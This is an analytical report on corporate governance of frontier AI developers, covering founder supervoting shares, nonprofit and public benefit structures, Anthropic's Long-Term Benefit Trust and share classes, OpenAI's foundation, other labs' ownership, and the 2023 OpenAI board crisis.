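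Courts can still constrain a leader who controls the vote. In most disputes they apply the business judgment rule, under which they won't second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith. But a controlling shareholder who does business with her own company can face a much stricter test called entire fairness, and may have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Because of her control, she has a legal duty that small shareholders don't have. According to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Delaware's courts have been inconsistent, sometimes deferring to founders who run their companies and sometimes widening the definition of control so that the stricter test applies.

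The stricter test mainly applies to deals in which the founder gets something that other shareholders do not. A costly precaution that brings her no money would usually come under the business judgment rule, so the courts probably constrain a founder less when she acts on her convictions than when she tries to enrich herself.

### The argument over permanent control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) defends founder control as a way to protect sincere beliefs. Goshen and Hamdani think founders want control mainly to carry out a plan that they believe will beat the market, though they cannot prove it to anyone else. Most earlier theories held that founders want control to take more than their share of a company's value. Such plans take years, and investors may lose faith halfway through. If results are poor, investors often can't tell whether the founder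 is incompetent, the setback is temporary or the company has been unlucky. Investors and founders may also disagree even when they have the same information.

Their example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to start selling at once, but Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At his second company, he again resisted going into production, and the investors replaced him. He insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. This history shows why founders value control. Investors aren't necessarily wrong to resist it, though, since Ford's second company became Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed.

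Goshen and Hamdani's defence covers only some of the beliefs that might lead a founder to spend heavily on precaution. A founder who thinks that accidents would ruin the company has a vision in their sense, because all the shareholders will benefit if she is right. A founder who would accept lower profits to protect the public has no such vision, though supervoting shares protect her just as much. Her aim isn't quite what they call a private benefit either, since their examples are pride, fame and political power, which only the founder enjoys.

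Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founder control gets worse with time. A founder who was the best person to run a company at its listing may not be the best twenty years later, after the market has changed. Her stake also tends to shrink as she sells shares, which leaves her with less to lose from bad decisions. Other shareholders can't expect her to give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose ending it would raise the company's value by $1 billion, she owns 10% of the equity, and control is worth $150 million to her. She would gain $100 million and lose $150 million, so she keeps control, although the other shareholders would gain $900 million if she gave it up.

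Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause as a remedy, a charter term that turns supervoting shares into ordinary ones. They favour a fixed time limit, which the other shareholders could vote to extend. Other sunset clauses take effect when the founder dies, leaves, transfers her shares or falls below a certain stake. Adams and Ferreira report on a 2019 study by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, which found that about two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset clause, but that the controller could avoid triggering most of these clauses. Only 15% of the dual-class companies that had listed between 1994 and 2015 had merged their share classes by the end of the study.

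A time limit on supervoting shares would probably reduce a founder's latitude of objectives years before she lost her extra votes, because she would need the support of shareholders who might soon be able to dismiss her.

### What happens at dual-class companies

Many companies now list with dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that listed in the United States in 2025, or 41%, compared with about 10% since 1980. Among technology companies, 15 of the 31 that listed in 2025 were dual-class. Adams and Ferreira use a narrower sample and find that the proportion rose from about 10% in 2000 to 35% in 2025.

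A dual-class company isn't necessarily under its founder's control. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2022 study by Laura Field and Michelle Lowry of companies that listed between 1988 and 2017. Only about a third of the dual-class companies were founder firms, and in nearly 60% the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. In many of the others, a parent company held the supervoting shares. So researchers who treat dual-class status as a sign that the chief executive has wide discretion will often be wrong, at least for older data.

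Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for signs that insiders (executives and directors) use their extra votes at other shareholders' expense. At the 503 American companies in their main sample, insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the equity. As the ratio of votes to equity rose:

- other shareholders valued the company's cash less;
- chief executives received more pay;
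- share prices reacted worse to the company's acquisitions, and managers were less likely to abandon an unpopular one;
- large investments in plant and equipment added less to shareholder value.

The result for cash is the weakest of the four. Each one-point rise in the ratio reduced the value of an extra dollar of cash by about four cents, and the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Adams and Ferreira point out that the ratio rises when insiders own less equity as well as when they have more votes, so their small stakes could be the cause.

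These findings fit the idea that supervoting shares widen latitude of objectives, but they give little information about what the objectives are. Higher pay is plainly in the chief executive's own interest. But shareholders would value cash less whether they expected the founder to waste it on a bad acquisition or to spend it on precautions they thought excessive.

Newer evidence is more favorable to founder control, at least for young companies. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) used records from 1971 to 2022 to follow about 230 companies that switched to dual-class shares and about 350 that gave them up. It measured value by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. In the year companies switched to dual-class shares, their q rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept a single class. Most of the gain lasted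 five years, but it had essentially disappeared after ten. Patent output also rose after the switch and stayed higher.

Kim and colleagues explain this with a model in which founders work harder on company-specific projects when they know that nobody can fire them afterward. They therefore warn that sunset clauses might weaken founders' incentives. Companies without such clauses temporarily lost value when they merged their share classes, but the mergers had no clear effect at companies with sunset clauses. Founders at those companies may have put in less effort from the start because they expected to lose control.

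The study follows the same companies before and after a change in the balance of votes, which avoids some of the selection problems in comparisons between companies. Others remain, because a founder may ask for more votes just when she has a promising project. Many of the changes date from the 1980s, when companies feared hostile takeovers. The study did not measure beliefs, so the extra patents could mean that founders worked harder, or that they were free to pursue long projects they had always favoured.

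Ritter's figures on returns look even better for dual-class shares. Over the three years after listing, dual-class technology companies returned 18.6 percentage points more than similar established firms, while single-class ones returned 2.4 points less. But a few very large successes can raise these averages a lot, and founders of the most promising companies are best able to insist on control.

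Supervoting shares seem to protect leaders from takeovers more than from replacement by the board. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives last longer at dual-class companies. They also discuss a 2025 study in which Yifat Aran and others compared 79 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Chief executives left for reasons other than a sale of the company at similar rates, 7.0% a year at the dual-class companies and 7.6% at the others, but buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others. However, a founder who gives up the top job may keep her votes and go on choosing the directors, so the length of her tenure is a poor measure of her influence.

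Adams and Ferreira list whether dual-class shares help chief executives carry out their visions as a topic for future research. The claim that founders' votes strengthen the influence of their beliefs is an inference from related findings, such as the 2013 study in which chief executives' politics mattered more where they had more power than their boards. The causation could also run the other way, with strong beliefs giving leaders discretion even without supervoting shares. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2024 model by Jiang and Laux in which a board gives a chief executive with strong convictions more latitude, even when it thinks she is wrong, because overruling her would reduce her motivation.

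### Organisations without owners

A nonprofit can make a profit, but it can't distribute the money to the people who control it. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, treat this rule, called the nondistribution constraint, as the defining feature of a nonprofit. Under this rule, nobody gets richer by watching the managers closely, and nobody can buy the organisation to replace them. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, concludes that only boards check managers, and that boards rarely answer to anyone outside the organisation.

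The rule also changes what managers give up when they follow their own preferences. In *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, Warren explains that people who can't take profits home have to use them for something else, which is usually worth less to them. Suppose an extra safety check costs $100,000, and the head of an organisation values it as much as $60,000 in her own pocket. If she is the sole owner of a business, she would keep the $100,000. If she runs a nonprofit, her best alternative might be a larger office that she values at $50,000, so she pays for the check. A nonprofit leader who valued the check at only $20,000 would choose the office, so removing the owners gives a leader's preferences more influence without making them better.

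In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) explain why even a selfish founder might give up the right to an organization's profits by making it a nonprofit. Donors, customers and employees may fear that a founder will win their trust, then cut quality and pocket the savings. Giving up the profits makes a founder's promise not to do this easier to believe. But founders who care about something other than money presumably find the nonprofit form more attractive. If nonprofits spend more on their leaders' causes than for-profit firms do, some of the difference will be due to the kind of person who founds them.

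The absence of owners may also benefit senior staff rather than the leader. Glaeser expects nonprofits to become rather like workers' cooperatives, run largely for the benefit of their most valuable staff. A hospital's senior doctors or a university's professors could then influence the institution's priorities more than its president does.

A nonprofit's leader is also constrained by money, because a nonprofit can't sell shares. It can build up savings, and Glaeser and Shleifer mention Californian nonprofit hospitals that saved a windfall from the state government. But a nonprofit that needs far more than donors and savings can provide may have to raise money through a for-profit company it controls, as OpenAI has done. That company's investors may then demand rights of their own.

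The head of a nonprofit, unlike a founder with supervoting shares, is usually an employee whom the board can dismiss by majority vote. In many nonprofits the directors also choose their own successors. The leader may have more freedom than almost any head of a listed company if the directors are her friends, but she may have very little if they are independent and have firm views about the organisation's purpose, and she has no votes to replace them.

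State attorneys general, who are responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, can also intervene. They can sue directors who misuse money or abandon the purpose, and ask a court to remove them. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association in 2020. Four years later a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led it for about three decades, had misspent its money, and a judge barred him from any paid position there for ten years. The case shows that this kind of enforcement can work but can be very slow. It also works better against leaders who enrich themselves than against leaders with a controversial view of how to pursue the charity's purpose.

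These arguments concern incentives and oversight, so the claim that nonprofit control makes a leader's beliefs matter more is an inference. The 2014 finding that leaders matter most where ownership and governance give them little guidance partly supports this inference, but that study measured leaders' effects on results and did not measure their beliefs.

### Public benefit corporations

Henry Ford's majority of the votes did not give him complete control of his company's money. He owned 58% of Ford Motor when he stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. Two minority shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court let him expand his factories but ordered the company to pay a large dividend. He might well have won on the dividend too if he had defended his plan as a way to increase long-run profits.

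Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view in 2010 in a case about craigslist, a private company. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to protect the site's culture of public service. The court struck down the defence because the controlling shareholders had not shown that it served shareholders' financial interests.

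Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Suppose a board is considering a six-month delay for extra safety tests, and the delay would cost $30 million and probably never pay for itself. In an ordinary company, the directors would need to connect the delay to the company's long-run value. Courts usually accept such explanations, but the directors would take a risk if they openly said that shareholders would lose out. In a public benefit corporation, they could say so and defend the delay as a fair balance of the three interests.

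The directors could also defend releasing the product immediately. Delaware law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest, and it protects their balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and choose something a person of sound judgment could approve. The broader purpose therefore lets directors defend more options but does not require them to choose the most cautious one. In the earlier formula, it would move spending closer to the leader's ideal.

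Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, even those the purpose is meant to help. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only own shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. For a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion. When the company lists, it falls to $2 million, which many investment funds could meet. Listing exposes directors to more potential lawsuits, although the lenient standard would still make those suits hard to win. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit.

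The claim that public benefit status strengthens the influence of leaders' beliefs is an inference from the law, and the effect probably depends on who has the votes. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation still elect its directors, so a hired chief executive whose caution costs them money may be safe from a lawsuit but still lose her job. A founder with a majority of the votes is protected from both the lawsuit and dismissal. She may also be able to decide whether the company keeps its public purpose, because since 2020 Delaware has allowed a company to give up public benefit status by an ordinary majority vote, unless its charter requires more.

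## Who can overrule the leaders of frontier AI developers?

Formal control is the legal right to decide, or to replace those who decide, through votes, board seats or charter terms. Who holds it varies widely among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta can each outvote all other shareholders combined. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI lack that voting power, and at both companies a body set up to protect the mission chooses most or all of the directors who could dismiss them. Anthropic and SpaceX have listed on Nasdaq, but neither listing gave outside shareholders the power to overrule the founders.

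### Anthropic's founders and their single share

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, listed in November 2026 with five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A. The table below follows the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus the company filed in October. "General vote" means the vote on matters put to shareholders as a whole.

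| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
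| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Large investments in Anthropic can carry no votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. Together they own more than a quarter of the company but have no say in who directs it.

The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

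A majority of the founders (four, while there are seven) must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one is undecided, while 70% of the Class A votes are against. The Class F votes then also go 70% against, and the merger fails. Outside shareholders can therefore decide the general vote only when the founders are divided.

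The share has no fixed end date of the kind Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend. It disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, each founder's departure concentrates control further. If three founders were left, any two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Anthropic's seven founders own little of the company compared with founders who rely on ordinary supervoting shares. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, which implies that each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven together own about 10%. If their shares carried ten votes each and everyone else's carried one, the founders would have a narrow majority of about 52%. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them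 with about 2% of the company between them. Ten-vote shares would then give them only 17% of the votes, while the Class F share would still give them 50.1%.

The pledge also makes it cheaper for the founders to follow their convictions. Once they own 2% instead of 10%, $100 million of spending that never pays off will cost them $2 million together instead of $10 million. If they care about the charities that receive their shares, they may still mind the charities' losses. Otherwise, they lose little money by taking precautions that other shareholders think excessive, or by doing anything else those shareholders would oppose.

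### The trust that elects most of the directors

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust is meant to make directors balance profit against the public benefit when a decision's consequences would reach far beyond the company.

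Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, so four directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei even if all seven founders wanted to keep him. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to replace those four directors, because the general vote doesn't cover those seats. Amodei therefore has less formal protection from dismissal than Musk or Zuckerberg.

How much this matters depends on who the trustees are. In October 2026 there were four, with one position empty:

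- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

None of Anthropic's trustees became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could therefore be better at spotting a dishonest executive than at judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

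The trustees also choose their own successors. According to Zinner, they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone. The founders helped select the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees resemble the nonprofit boards that Glaeser worried about, which answer to hardly anyone outside the organisation, except that the trustees oversee a company with shareholders.

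The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, and Frazier had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus that the board must decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was unsafe, they could advise against it and press the directors they elected to intervene. If those directors declined, the trustees could replace them and hope the new ones would act, but that may take weeks, and releasing a model takes a day. The trust is therefore better placed to change the company's general direction than to stop a single decision.

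Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter before it listed, counts both among the directors the trust chose.

### Can founders and employees override the trust?

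Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a narrower power that applies only to the "designated" director, one of the trust's four directors. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote.

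This power affects the most important seat on the board, though it is less than a general right to override the trust. The trust can fill three seats without anyone's approval and the founders can fill another three, so the designated director has the deciding vote when they disagree. The nominating committee and the employees can stop the trust from appointing its preferred person to that seat or removing the person already there, but they apparently can't fill it with someone the trust hasn't nominated. If this is the power Mowshowitz has in mind, the founders' side can deny the trust a reliable majority of the board but can't take the majority for itself.

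Who sits on the nominating committee therefore matters a lot. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", so Nasdaq doesn't require the committee to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. A founder therefore helps decide whether the trust's choice for the deciding seat goes to a staff vote. It is unusual for an exemption that applies because one body has control to help another group check that body.

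The employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), another Reuters report, described these shares as a way to break ties on some issues. Staff who admire the founders would probably side with them in most disputes, but many employees might side with the trust if it objected to the founders weakening the company's safety commitments.

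The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left the trust with three of the six serving directors, although it had the right to elect a majority of the board. Under the charter in force before the listing, according to loops, Dario Amodei could break ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but probably not in a vote on when to release a model.

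The prospectus is less definite about safety decisions that reduce returns. Its cover mentions the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, which would usually protect Anthropic's directors whether they put safety or profit first. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down at the frontier only if the whole industry did. An investor relying on the prospectus would have little idea how much profit the directors might give up for safety.

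### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI is still private, although Fortune (2026) reported in June that it was expected to list. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26% of the equity, but it controls the business through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the right to appoint and remove every director. (Anthropic's Class N stock, by contrast, has no votes.) OpenAI's other investors therefore cannot elect any directors, even though together they hold most of the equity.

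On paper, the OpenAI foundation's power to replace the whole board is stronger than the Anthropic trust's right to elect four of seven directors. No founder has a majority of the general vote, and no staff vote can block an appointment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had no equity in the company at the time of the restructuring. Formally, his position is much like that of the head of a nonprofit. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

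The foundation's independence from the business is doubtful because many of its directors, including Altman, also sit on the commercial board. Directors who have approved a plan for the company may find it hard to veto it for the foundation. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the final settlement gives more protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

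The settlement came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the restructuring in court. They agreed not to, on several conditions:

- On matters of safety and security, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission and have to leave shareholders' returns aside.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, and can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.
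- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not be directors of the business.
- OpenAI has to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The condition on shareholders' returns goes further than Anthropic's balancing duty, because OpenAI's directors aren't supposed to weigh returns at all when they decide a safety question. But they first have to recognise it as a safety question, and almost any product launch can look like an ordinary commercial decision to people who want it to go ahead.

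Of the bodies at either company, the Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power to stop a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a director of the foundation but not of the business. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He can attend meetings of the commercial board but can't vote there. His appointment, about a month before the attorneys general's deadline, gave the foundation two directors who are not directors of the business. It adds expertise that few directors have but doesn't change who holds the majority on either board.

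Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. As chief executive, Altman or someone he designates then ordinarily decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but only by overruling a decision that the chief executive has made or is about to make. Stokel-Walker distinguishes between having the legal right to intervene and using it. Aprill adds that outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

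The conditions may also not last. A critic of the structure told Fortune that if investors disliked the structure enough to threaten a stock market listing, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, but the foundation's rights rest partly on an agreement between OpenAI and two elected officials who will eventually be replaced.

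### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira's 2026 paper, puts Musk's holding in SpaceX at more than 80% of the votes and about 42% of the equity. He can therefore elect the directors, who are the only people who could dismiss him as chief executive. No trust or foundation has its own seats on the board.

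Musk's equity gives him a stronger financial reason to care about returns than Anthropic's founders have. He bears about $42 million of every $100 million that SpaceX spends without a return. If he wanted xAI to spend heavily on safety, or on a race to build larger models, nobody could vote him down, but he would pay for much of it himself.

Zuckerberg is chief executive and board chair of Meta, which has been publicly listed since 2012, and he has about 60% of the votes, according to Benzinga. Meta's supervoting shares carry ten votes each. By the formula in the last section, someone who held all of them would need only about 13% of the equity to have 60% of the votes. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg has voted them down each time. Fortune reported in 2026 that Meta had created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told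 its directors that he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions. This suggests that a controlling founder can get even the share structure changed to suit his circumstances.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, control its parent company, Alphabet, but neither is chief executive. Together they have just over half of the votes, again through shares with ten votes each. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has very few votes, so he can keep his job only as long as the founders are content. Each founder has roughly a quarter of the votes, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide, much as Anthropic's Class A shareholders could if its founders were divided.

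Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the Alphabet subsidiary that develops most of Google's AI models. Alphabet's management can replace him or change his budget without asking shareholders. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years to get more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. Hassabis has access to more money and computing power than most founders, so he probably has wide latitude of action. His latitude of objectives extends only as far as Pichai, Page and Brin allow. His beliefs are therefore a weaker basis for predicting Google's safety spending than they would be if he had the voting control that Zuckerberg has at Meta.

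### DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng founded both. Chinese company records from early 2025 indicated that he controlled about 84% of DeepSeek. The company had not relied on venture capital, so he had no outside investors on the board to persuade. Judging by ownership alone, he was then one of the freest leaders in the industry, close to an owner-manager with no outside shareholders. But votes are a particularly incomplete guide to who can overrule the leader of a Chinese company, because the government can intervene without owning any shares.

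In the United States, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and soon raised about $2 billion. Investors were willing to back her even though, according to press reports at the time, her vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows this if the company's charter provides for it. On a board of five, for example, four directors might cast one vote each while the founder casts five.

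A weighted vote lets a founder win at a board meeting, whereas a founder with supervoting shares can replace directors who disagree with her but can be outvoted until she does. A weighted vote also prevents the gradual loss of control that Ewens and Malenko found at venture-backed companies. If the weighting grew with the size of the board, Murati's investors could add as many directors as they liked without getting a majority. Later investors may insist on different terms as the company needs more money.

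### What the 2026 listings changed

The listing increased the founders' control of Anthropic. They had no extra votes before it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under the old charter, loops found, common shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one and the trust elected four. The investors chose Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Since the listing, the general vote has covered all three seats that the trust does not fill, so the founders can decide who takes the investors' former seat.

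Investors may also have lost a way to restrain the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the trust, describes a safeguard that allowed a supermajority of shareholders to act against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The old charter did not include this power, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. If the power still exists and is exercised by general shareholder vote, outside shareholders can no longer use it alone, because they have less than half of the votes. The founders could still use it with enough support from others.

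If the Class F share disappeared, outside shareholders could elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. But the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of those directors in any one year. The trust would still elect the majority, and its Class T share has no expiry date. This is why Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

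Disclosure improved much more than voting rights did. Shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, loops was working out the company's structure from its charter and complaining that important agreements were secret. The prospectus set out the five classes of stock, and Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts and report major events. Investors can sue if the prospectus contained serious misstatements, so a false claim about safety testing could become expensive. A company can reduce that risk by making vaguer claims as well as by doing more testing.

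Lawsuits over the public benefit purpose also became easier to bring. Shareholders of a private company need a 2% stake to sue, which was worth $19.3 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The threshold that applies now is $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November. Such a case would still be hard to win, and a shareholder is more likely to complain about too much spending on safety than too little.

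SpaceX's listing had a similar effect on disclosure. It had even less effect on control, because Musk already had most of the votes. SpaceX's shareholders may find it harder to sue than Anthropic's do, because SpaceX is a Texas corporation and Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to own as much as 3% of its shares before they can sue on its behalf. For a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion of stock.

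Neither listing gave outsiders enough votes to defeat founders who vote together. The main formal checks on leaders are the trust at Anthropic and the foundation at OpenAI, and both existed before Anthropic listed. The next table shows who formally controlled each developer in December 2026, but the figures for DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab date from 2025 and may have changed.

| Developer | Listed or private | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Leader's share of votes | Leader's share of equity |
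|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed | The trust elects four directors, with a check on one of them; the general vote elects three | A majority of the board | Dario Amodei is one of seven founders who jointly direct 50.1% of the general vote | About 1.4%; all seven founders, about 10% |
| OpenAI | Private | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, which the foundation can replace | Altman has no vote as a shareholder in electing directors | None at the 2025 restructuring |
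| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed | Shareholders, in practice Musk | The board, which Musk can replace | More than 80% | About 42% |
| Meta | Listed | Shareholders, in practice Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | About 60% | About 13% |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed | Shareholders, in practice Page and Brin if they agree | The board for Pichai; Alphabet's management for Hassabis | Pichai and Hassabis, very little; Page and Brin, just over half together | Pichai and Hassabis, very little; Page and Brin, roughly a tenth together |
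| DeepSeek | Private | Its owners, in practice Liang | Liang, as controlling owner | About 84%, if votes follow ownership | About 84%, directly or through other firms |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Private | Shareholders, with extra votes for the founders | The board, where Murati's vote outweighs the rest | A majority on the board | Not public |

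## What limits AI developers' leaders besides votes?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, then agreed to his return within five days. Staff and outside investors had no votes, but the board reversed its decision because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. A leader's effective discretion is the freedom they have in practice, which depends on staff, investors, suppliers, rivals and governments as well as votes. It can be much smaller than formal control suggests or, as in Altman's case, much larger.

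### Five days at OpenAI

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, give the sequence:

- **17 November:** The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati became interim chief executive.
- **18 November:** According to press reports, the board already wanted both men back, because of pressure from investors and employees.
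- **19 November:** The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.
- **20 November:** Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned.
- **22 November:** Altman and Brockman returned, under a new board of three that included only one of the directors who had dismissed Altman.

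Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Its job offers made the staff's threat to leave credible. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, so they could leave together without losing their income or colleagues.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been "very worried" that the employees would all leave, The American Bazaar reports. According to Courthouse News, he tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft, an investor with no votes, also had a say in who would oversee OpenAI. Its executives discussed candidates for the new board with Altman, in messages that GeekWire describes. Nadella acknowledged opposing one of them,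 the former Google executive Diane Greene, because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker notes. The crisis was therefore not a simple contest between safety and profit. The employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, but they also had money at stake. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

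Hutzschenreuter and Kleindienst's definition of discretion fits the board's position well. The directors knew they could dismiss Altman, and the law allowed it, but the option was outside the "zone of acceptance" of people the company could not do without. The same people gave Altman more freedom from his board but made him more dependent on them. A better-prepared board might have done better. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about why it had acted, and some employees might have stayed if they had heard a convincing reason.

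### Researchers who can leave

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rival companies compete to hire them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this competition can improve safety. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His claim is plausible, but it is hard to check because he is describing his own company's appeal and calls the practice only "X".

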